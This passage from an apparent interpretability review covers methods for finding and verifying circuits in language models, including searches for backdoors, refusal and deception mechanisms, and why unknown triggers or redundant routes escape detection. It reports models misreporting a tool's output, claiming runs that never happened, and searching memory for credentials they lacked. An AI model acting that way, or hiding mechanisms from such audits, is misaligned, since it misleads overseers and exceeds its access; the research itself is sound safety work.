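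The diagnostic doesn't bound joint effects either, so backup heads can pass it. Researchers can check the joint effect of all the components left off the list by patching them together, which takes one more run per prompt pair.

### Testing a finished circuit

Testing a finished circuit on new prompts can give a statistical lower bound on how often the circuit as a whole agrees with the full model. Suppose the two give the same answer on all 299 randomly chosen prompts. If the true rate of agreement were 99% or lower, the chance of a perfect record would be at most 5%. The researcher can therefore be 95% confident that the circuit agrees with the model on more than 99% of prompts of this kind. The test takes about 900 forward passes, three per prompt, and doesn't assume that the effects of the circuit's components are additive.

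The prompts must be new, because a search that tries many circuits on the same 100 prompts can settle on one that does well on them only by chance.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) developed statistical tests for this purpose in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* and applied them to six published circuits in small models. The tests check whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit contains unnecessary parts. Circuits built into a model by hand met the criteria, while those found in trained transformers met them to varying degrees.

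Passing a test that assumes the circuit and model are equivalent can be weak evidence that they are. Suppose the circuit outscores the model on 58 of 100 prompts. If each were equally likely to score higher, a split at least this uneven would occur about 13% of the time, so a test at the usual 5% level would not reject equivalence. The same proportion on 1,000 prompts would reject it decisively. A researcher who wants to show that the circuit is good enough should start by assuming that it isn't, as in the AtP* diagnostic.

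### Proving agreement over a region of inputs

A sample can miss inputs between the tested ones. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) instead uses neural network verification to cover a continuous region of inputs. Given a network, a range of inputs and a forbidden kind of output, a verifier searches for a proof that no input in the range produces such an output.

Suppose a tiny model computes

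f(z) = max(0, z) + 0.5 · max(0, z − 1)

and the circuit keeps only the first term, with the second fixed at zero. At z = 0.8 the two agree exactly. They also agree everywhere between 0.7 and 0.9, and a verifier can prove this. But if the region extends to 1.2, the difference reaches 0.1, so the circuit fails when the allowed error is 0.05. A test at z = 0.8 alone would not reveal this.

Verifiers normally examine one network at a time, so Hadad and colleagues join the full model and a copy of the circuit into a larger network with a shared input. The verifier must then prove that the two outputs never differ by more than the allowed error δ.

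They also verify what happens when the activations outside the circuit vary. The circuit receives a fixed input, and the activations outside it come from running the full model on any input from a chosen region. The proof covers every replacement activation that inputs in the region can produce. This addresses the problem that faithfulness scores depend on which replacement activations researchers choose, at least within the region.

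The experiments used α-β-CROWN, a leading verifier, on image classifiers that are standard in verification research. Even infinitesimal changes could make circuits found by sampling disagree with the model, while the verified circuits agreed with it throughout the region.

Hadad and colleagues also distinguish four degrees of minimality. In one example, six components each output 0 or 1, and the model outputs 1 if an odd number of them do. Given inputs x₁ and x₂, v₁ outputs x₂, v₂ and v₃ output x₁, v₄ and v₅ output 1 only when the inputs differ, and v₆ always outputs 0. The full model therefore always outputs x₂.

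| Circuit | Type | What the guarantee still allows |
|---|---|---|
| All six components | quasi-minimal | v₆ does nothing |
| v₁, v₂, v₃ | locally minimal | v₂ and v₃ can go together |
| v₂, v₄ | subset-minimal | v₁ alone is a smaller circuit |
| v₁ | cardinally minimal | nothing smaller works |

In a locally minimal circuit, removing any one component breaks the circuit, but removing two together may not. If adding components to a working circuit never breaks it, then removing two must also break it. Otherwise, if the circuit still worked without components v₂ and v₃, we could add v₃ back and have a working circuit that lacks only v₂, which contradicts local minimality. In language models, adding a component can break a working circuit, because some attention heads lower the score of the right answer.

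Stronger guarantees require more checks. With N components, finding a quasi-minimal circuit takes on the order of log N checks, while finding a locally minimal one can take on the order of N². For the 32,000 edges of GPT-2 small, that is about 15 checks compared with up to about a billion. Each check is a complete verification problem, which can take far more computation than a forward pass, so proofs of this kind are a long way from covering large language models.

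### Whether other data would give the same circuit

Even a proof that a circuit works doesn't show that the search would find it again from slightly different prompts. Repeating the search on random subsets of the prompts can provide evidence that it would.

Suppose a researcher has 100 prompt pairs and runs 1,000 searches, each using a random selection that includes each pair with a probability of 10%. The final circuit contains every component that appears in more than half of the searches. If someone replaces r of the 100 pairs, a search is unaffected whenever its selection includes none of them, which has a probability of 0.9ʳ. The chance that a component appears can therefore fall by at most

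1 − 0.9ʳ

Replacing five pairs can lower a component's probability of appearing in a search by at most 0.41. If a component appears in 950 of the 1,000 searches, its true probability is very likely above 0.92, so it would stay above one half whichever five pairs were replaced. For seven pairs, the maximum fall is 0.52, so even if a component appears in every search, its probability isn't guaranteed to stay above one half.

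*Certified Circuits* (2026) uses random subsampling in this way to certify the output of existing discovery algorithms, and applies the method to image classifiers. The argument doesn't depend on how the search works. In the example above, 1,000 attribution patching searches would take about 40,000 forward-pass equivalents, because each uses about ten prompt pairs. A thousand ACDC runs would take much more compute.

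A component can be stable without being important, because a biased search can make the same mistake every time. An important component can also be too unstable to certify, for example when a search picks each of two backup heads about half the time.

### Prompts unlike the tested ones

The statistical guarantees extend at most to new prompts drawn in the same way as the tested ones. Suppose a component matters only when a rare phrase appears, which happens in one of every 10,000 prompts. A test with 300 random prompts has about a 3% chance of including the phrase. An effect of 3 on those rare prompts adds only 0.0003 to the component's average effect, far too little for the AtP* diagnostic to detect. To have a 95% chance of seeing the phrase, the researcher would need about 30,000 prompts or a way to guess what the phrase might be.

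Stability certificates have a similar limit. In the example with 100 prompt pairs, the guarantee holds when five pairs are replaced, but changing the task or language would replace all 100.

Formal verification covers infinitely many inputs, but only within the chosen region. For images, a small region contains many slightly altered versions of the same picture. Text consists of separate tokens, so a small region around a prompt's embeddings may contain no other real prompt, and the proof might not cover even a simple paraphrase. A larger region could include more prompts, but the circuit is then more likely to fail somewhere in it and is harder to verify.

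## Searching frontier models for safety-relevant mechanisms

Most circuit studies use tasks where a model chooses one word, such as a name or a verb form. Safety researchers want to locate the mechanisms behind more complicated behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, responding to a hidden trigger, deceiving users or recognising a test. They can use the same search methods, but suitable prompts are harder to find, the results are harder to score, and missing a component can do more harm.

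### Missing triggers and unclear scores

A hidden trigger, or backdoor, makes a model behave differently when its input contains a particular phrase or style. A researcher who knows the trigger can make nearly perfect matched prompts by adding or removing it. If the trigger is unknown, the researcher has no prompt that shows the behaviour. The components behind it may then have no effect in any run, in which case even exact patching cannot find them.

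Refusal is easy to produce but hard to isolate, because harmful and harmless requests usually differ in topic and vocabulary as well as in harmfulness. Patching therefore also picks up components that handle those differences. The decision to refuse may also form gradually. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) follows refusal across token positions and warns that treating it as one localised outcome may miss the mechanisms that lead to it.

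A model's output alone doesn't show which mechanism to search for when studying deception, because a false statement can be a mistake, a guess or a lie, and the words may be identical in all three cases. Awareness of being tested may not appear in the output either. In automated tests of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found signs of such awareness in 7.6% of the model's turns, and in most of these the model didn't mention it. Researchers can build matched prompts by telling the model either that it is in a test or that it is in an ordinary conversation, but the model may process that statement differently from clues it has to notice itself.

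Scoring also takes more work when answers are long. Suppose that disabling a component lowers the rate of some behaviour from 20% to 10%. For that difference to equal four standard errors, researchers need about 400 sampled answers with the component and 400 without it, and a person or program has to grade them all. Researchers can avoid the sampling by fixing the text of an answer and measuring the probability the model assigns to it. That takes one run, but the result partly depends on the exact wording.

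### A budget for a trillion-parameter model

Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released with open weights in January 2026, has about a trillion parameters and 61 layers with 64 attention heads each. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that in most of its MLP blocks, a router chooses a few of many small networks, called experts, to process each token. In every layer after the first, a token passes through eight of 384 experts and one expert that is always active. Each expert has 2,048 neurons. The first layer has an ordinary MLP block as wide as nine experts, so each token uses 61 × 9 × 2,048 neurons, or about 1.1 million.

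Suppose a researcher has 1,000 matched pairs of 4,000-token transcripts and a score that takes one run to measure. The budget below also assumes that 100 components matter, whichever unit the researcher chooses, and that their effects are additive. Each method has its own assumptions too:

- **Gradients** rank all 100 among the top 200, and the researcher verifies those 200 on every pair.
- **Group tests** use Hwang's method separately on every pair, always give the right answer, and end with verification of the 100 components on every pair.
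- **Random subsets** need ten times the noiseless LASSO minimum, to allow for unequal effects and differences between prompts. The runs are spread over the 1,000 pairs, and the researcher again verifies 100 components.

For learned features, the table uses a dictionary of 2 million features for one layer, the same size as the one OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes for a middle layer of GPT-4o. All columns after the second give numbers of forward passes.

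| Components | Number | Exact sweep | Gradients | Group tests | Random subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, whole transcript | 3,904 | 3.9 million | 0.2 million | 0.9 million | 0.12 million |
| Features in one layer | 2 million | 2 billion | 0.2 million | 1.8 million | 0.13 million |
| Heads at each token | 15.6 million | 15.6 billion | 0.2 million | 2.1 million | 0.14 million |
| Active neurons at each token | 4.5 billion | 4.5 trillion | 0.2 million | 2.9 million | 0.15 million |

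Each token uses about 32 billion of the model's parameters, so one run takes roughly 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations, or about a second on one modern GPU at a realistic speed. The sweep of whole heads takes 45 GPU-days, which a well-funded team can afford, but the sweep of neurons takes about 140,000 GPU-years. The gradient search takes about 57 GPU-hours for any of the four units.

Random subsets look best in theory, but the figure for neurons assumes that nearly all of them have practically no effect. If a typical unimportant neuron had a thousandth of the effect of an important one, the 4.5 billion small effects would together produce 45 times the variance of the 100 large ones, and the search would need about 2 million runs. Group tests have a similar problem, because their first groups would contain 45 million neurons each.

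The gradient figure depends on how high the ranking places the important components. If one of them ranked 10,000th, testing every component down to that rank on all 1,000 pairs would take 10 million runs. It is more sensible to test the top 10,000 on ten pairs each, which takes 100,000 runs, and then test only the promising ones on the other 990 pairs. This works if the important component has a clear effect on most prompts.

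The largest searches covered so far are much smaller than this. The Chinchilla study traced heads in a 70-billion-parameter model, and Guided-AP improved neuron estimates in a 32-billion-parameter model, but each scored only a single token.

### When a patch changes the router's choice

Mixture-of-experts models create an extra source of error for gradients. The router scores every expert and uses only those with the highest scores. A gradient captures the effect of a small change in a chosen expert's weight, but not the switch to another expert that a slightly larger change would cause.

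In an invented example, the router's last place can go to expert A or expert B. Their router scores are 0.52 and 0.50, and each expert's contribution to the output score is its router score times a constant, 2 for A and −2 for B. The router selects A, which contributes 1.04. Patching an earlier head lowers A's router score to 0.49, so the router switches to B, which contributes −1.00. The true effect is −1.00 − 1.04 = −2.04. The gradient-based estimate keeps A in place with a slightly lower weight, which gives (0.49 − 0.52) × 2 = −0.06.

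Averaging the slopes at several points between the prompts doesn't capture a jump that occurs between two of those points, because neither slope includes it. Exact patching, group tests and random subsets all handle the jump correctly, as long as the router recomputes its choice during the patched run.

Researchers can identify where to expect this error without extra runs. While doing the clean and corrupted runs, they can record which experts the model uses, then list the tokens where the choice differs or where the last chosen expert scored only slightly higher than the next one. Components that strongly influence routing at those tokens are worth testing exactly, even if their gradient estimates are small.

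### Screening 2 million features at OpenAI

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, used gradients and then causal checks on models with undesirable behaviour. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to re-express a model's activations as learned features. The ones in this paper typically had 2 million features.

Their first model had learned to give inaccurate health information and had also become misaligned in other ways. They did not need matched prompts, because the model sometimes behaved well and sometimes badly on the same prompt. They collected 35 pairs of good and bad answers, each pair from the same prompt, and looked for features that favoured the bad answer in each pair.

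The estimate works like attribution patching, with the feature's average activity in place of a corrupted one. For feature i at token t, it is

δ(i, t) = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

where a is the activation, ā is its average over many ordinary prompts, d is the feature's direction, and g is the gradient of the answer's loss, which is higher for less probable answers. The team averaged this estimate over the prompt and subtracted the corresponding figure for the good answer.

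Measuring the same effects exactly for 2 million features and 70 answers would take 140 million runs, even without testing each token separately. The gradient estimates take the equivalent of about 210 runs.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing then tested the top 100 features by steering with each one, and GPT-5 graded the answers. Many of the features moved the model towards or away from misaligned behaviour. For comparison, they also tested the 100 features whose activity differed most between the misaligned model and a normal one. Fewer of these had such an effect, and the average effect was smaller.

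A repeat of the search used 148 pairs of answers and a model that sometimes validated users' beliefs when it shouldn't. The same feature ranked first in both searches. It is most active on angry political writing, and steering with it increased misaligned behaviour by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%.

The results are good evidence that gradient screening can find useful features among millions. They give little indication of how many it missed, because the search covered only one layer and most of the other features on that layer were untested. Steering also doesn't show that the model normally relies on these features.

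### Features that are silent when it matters

A screening rule can exclude an entire class of features. OpenAI first looked for features that became more active after a model was trained on bad advice. It later examined the features whose activity fell most, which a search for increases alone would have missed, and found several that were related to a helpful assistant persona and had a causal role in aligned behaviour.

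*Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) raises the same problem for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. A jailbreak can suppress a safety feature, so a method limited to features active on that prompt will miss the suppressed feature. The paper's alternative scores features partly by how strongly the prompt suppresses them and how much they matter for safety. In a search with matched prompts, a simpler precaution is to compute the gradient estimates starting from each prompt in turn and examine features active in either run.

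### Attribution graphs

Anthropic introduced attribution graphs in 2025 to trace a model's computation on one prompt through learned features. They depend on a replacement model in which the connections between features are much simpler than in the original:

1. Train a network of learned features to reproduce the outputs of the original model's MLP blocks. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones.
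2. Run the original model on the prompt. Copy its attention weights and normalisation factors into the replacement model and hold them fixed.
3. Add an error term wherever the learned features fail to reproduce an MLP output, so that the replacement gives exactly the original answer on this prompt.
4. Calculate the direct effect of every active feature on later features and on the answer.
5. Remove the features and edges that contribute little to the answer through any path.
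6. Change some of the remaining features in the original model and check whether later features and the answer change as the graph predicts.

With the attention weights fixed, a feature's input is a weighted sum of earlier features' activities, so direct effects are linear. If an earlier feature has an activity of 3 and the connecting weight is 0.4, it contributes exactly 1.2. Attribution patching approximates effects with a slope, but in the replacement model the slope is exact for direct effects.

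The sixth step is necessary because the approximation error moves into the difference between the replacement and the original. Anything in the error terms remains unexplained. Holding attention fixed also hides why a head attended to one token instead of another, and a backdoor could work by changing where heads attend.

Interpreting a graph takes a lot of human work. In 2025, a prompt of only a few dozen words could take a few hours. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that tools such as attribution graphs have taught researchers a great deal but "don't speak for themselves".

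### Two answers to one sum

The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a practical use of an attribution graph. During automated tests, Anthropic noticed the model sometimes misreported a tool's output. In one transcript, the tool returned 492 for a math problem whose correct answer was 491, and the model claimed the tool had returned 491. Features related to deception were active, so the team investigated whether the model was trying to deceive the user.

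The graph suggested a less worrying cause. The model had already worked out its own answer, 491, while reading the problem. When it wrote its report, one mechanism attended to the tool's 492 and a stronger one attended to the earlier 491. Features related to deception became active after the model had written the wrong report, and other evidence suggested that it then recognised the report as false.

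This illustrates why active features are only a starting point for a causal search. They correctly indicated that something was wrong with the report but suggested the wrong reason. The conclusion is still tentative, because it comes from one transcript and the card doesn't report a test that blocks either mechanism in the original model.

Anthropic's later system cards focus more on monitoring activations across many transcripts. For Claude Mythos Preview, the company used features from one middle layer, chose some with gradient attribution, and checked their effects by steering. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 describes running probes, which detect a chosen concept in the activations, on every transcript during most of the later training. A tool that translates activations into short descriptions then helped an AI investigator examine suspicious cases. Anthropic's *System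 Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports using the same kind of tool on transcripts that behavioural monitoring had flagged.

In one of these, Mythos 5.1 claimed that a game strategy had won "in my runs", though it had never run the game. The tool's descriptions indicated that the model was inventing the experiment. Anthropic warns in the card for Mythos 5 that such descriptions can contain invented details and don't establish what the model is acting on.

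Compute probably explains part of this emphasis. A probe can use activations from a run that happens anyway, while a causal search needs many extra runs. But monitoring can narrow the search. If a monitor flags ten suspicious tokens in a 4,000-token transcript, searching only those tokens reduces the number of head-position pairs in Kimi K2.5 from 15.6 million to 39,040.

### Steering checks that reverse direction

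The Mythos Preview experiments also show that verifying features by steering them requires care. In one session, the model searched a computer's memory for credentials it lacked. Anthropic amplified a feature for unsafe and risky code, expecting more searching, but the model often stopped and refused. Suppressing the feature also made the model search less, because it used ordinary methods instead.

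In some other settings, moderate amplification made the unwanted action more common and strong amplification made it less common. A researcher who tested only one strength could conclude that the feature has the opposite role or no role. Steering checks should therefore use several strengths in both directions.

Anthropic also found that the effects of individual features often changed during later training, so a mechanism verified in an early version of a model has to be verified again in the released version.

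### SafeSeek's small circuits

*SafeSeek* searches for whole circuits behind safety behaviours. Yu, Fu and colleagues applied it to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, both with planted backdoors and with their ordinary safety training. The method learns two masks together, one that keeps a small circuit that produces the behaviour and another that keeps a nearly complete model that lacks it. Each mask is on or off in the forward pass, while the backward pass treats it as continuous so that gradient descent can adjust it.

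The backdoors had three kinds of trigger: a fixed phrase that caused a refusal, two letters that led to harmful answers, and a poetic style that caused wrong labels for news stories. The team needed only 100 examples per backdoor to learn the masks. They checked the results on prompts from other datasets and on tests of general ability.

The next table shows that the method selected only a small share of the components. Neurons in the table include every output of a weight matrix, except that the search for ordinary refusal treats each attention head as one unit.

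| Behaviour and model | Needed for the behaviour | Enough to produce it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Planted refusal, Llama | 0.42% of neurons | 1.7% of neurons |
| Planted refusal, Qwen | 0.18% of neurons | 6.8% of neurons |
| Ordinary refusal, Llama | 3.03% of heads and 0.79% of neurons | 0.32% of heads and 1.38% of neurons |

There is strong evidence that the first set is necessary for the planted refusal in Llama. Without this set, the trigger worked on none of the familiar prompts and 0.4% of the new ones, and the model gave normal answers again. Accuracy on school mathematics fell only from 72.5% to 72.0%.

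The poetic trigger was harder to disable. In Llama, it still worked on 15.2% of familiar prompts and 30.1% of new ones, so the selected neurons didn't account for the whole mechanism. In Qwen, it still worked on 10.9% of familiar prompts and 6.6% of new ones.

According to the paper's overlap figures, almost all the neurons that can produce the planted refusal on their own are still present in the model that no longer produces it. The neurons sufficient for the refusal are therefore almost entirely different from those needed for it. The paper takes the small overlap between circuit and clean model as evidence that the backdoor is separate from normal abilities. The overlap also means that neither set is a complete list of the components that can take part in the backdoor.

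The check on ordinary refusal has another weakness. In Llama, the small circuit by itself produced no harmful answers on the test prompts, but neither would a broken model that writes nonsense. In one of the paper's experiments, changing how the masks were trained seemed to remove a backdoor completely, but accuracy on school mathematics had fallen to zero. A low rate of harmful answers is convincing only alongside evidence that the model still writes sensible answers.

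*SafeEvo* (2026) searches for refusal circuits among MLP neurons. As a further control, it compares the effect of disabling a circuit with that of disabling a random set of neurons of the same density. It also repeats the extraction to see how much the circuits vary. It studies models before safety training, which already refuse a small fraction of harmful requests.

SafeSeek's results also affect the budget. Under its definition, Llama-3.1-8B has about 1.4 million neurons, so 0.42% is about 5,800, far more than the 100 assumed for Kimi K2.5. Verifying each neuron on 1,000 prompt pairs would take 5.8 million runs. At that density, yes-or-no group tests could reduce the number of tests by at most a factor of about 25 compared with a sweep. Testing the whole set together and then measuring a random sample of its neurons would make more sense.

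### Whether screening and verification are enough

A developer who wants to repair a known fault may not need to find every component involved. One verified feature can be enough to explain the failure, monitor for it or suggest a change in training, and the developer can test the model's behaviour afterwards. The OpenAI and Anthropic investigations are examples. For this purpose, 200 verified candidates are much more useful than a loose bound on billions of untested neurons.

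Coverage matters more when someone wants to claim that a mechanism is gone or that a model has no other route to the same behaviour. A missed backup head makes an explanation incomplete in ordinary research, but in a safety assessment it could let the behaviour return. Barez and colleagues point out that behavioural safety measures are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims, so testing the outputs may not reveal the mistake. They also list false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of interpretability.

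A coverage check adds too little compute to justify leaving it out. The AtP* diagnostic for missed components might take 4,000 extra runs, about 2% of the gradient search's budget for Kimi K2.5, and ten times as many would still add only 20%. The harder problem is that the diagnostic's bound wouldn't rule out a redundant pair of components or a trigger that none of the prompts contain.

I would therefore accept screening and verification as evidence that certain components cause a behaviour, but not as evidence that no others do. A claim that no others do should come with a bound, a joint test of all the remaining components, and a description of the prompts used. If nobody knows what triggers the behaviour, more of the budget should go to finding prompts that might trigger it than to a finer search through the components.

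### A test with planted mechanisms

Models with planted mechanisms could show how often screening misses something important. SafeSeek's backdoors have known triggers, but nobody knows in advance which components implement the backdoors. A better test would train a model to have a harmless backdoor, such as adding a fixed code word to its answer, while allowing only a secret set of components to change. The test's organisers could then restore those components to their original weights, separately and in groups, to see which ones matter.

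The test should include mechanisms that are difficult in different ways. Some should have a rare trigger, some should have two separate routes that can each produce the behaviour, and some should depend on the router of a mixture-of-experts model. A few models should have no backdoor, to measure false alarms. Unchanged components will also help produce the planted behaviour, so finding them shouldn't count as an error.

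Two teams would search each model with the same number of runs. One would use all its runs for gradient estimates and verification. The other would reserve a fifth of its runs for the diagnostic, group tests of the unselected components, and gradients from the corrupted side. Both would search once with the trigger and once with only a large collection of ordinary prompts.

The main measures would be the share of planted components each team finds and whether disabling the reported components stops the behaviour on new prompts. The organisers should also check any bounds that teams give on missed effects. No more than about one in 20 of a team's 95% bounds should turn out to be wrong.

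If screening alone stops the behaviour as often as the broader search does, the coverage checks add little in practice. They are worth the compute if screening regularly leaves intact a second route that the broader search finds. If both teams succeed with the trigger and fail without it, the main obstacle is finding the right prompts.

About 60 models with planted mechanisms would be enough for a useful result. If a method succeeded on all 59 models in a random sample, the organisers could be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 5% of models of that kind. With an 8-billion-parameter model, 4,000-token transcripts and 200,000 runs per search, two teams searching 60 models once each would need about 1,700 GPU-hours in total. Searching each model both with and without the trigger would double that. Mechanisms that arise in ordinary training may be more spread out than planted ones,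 so success on this test would be weaker evidence than failure about how well a method finds them.
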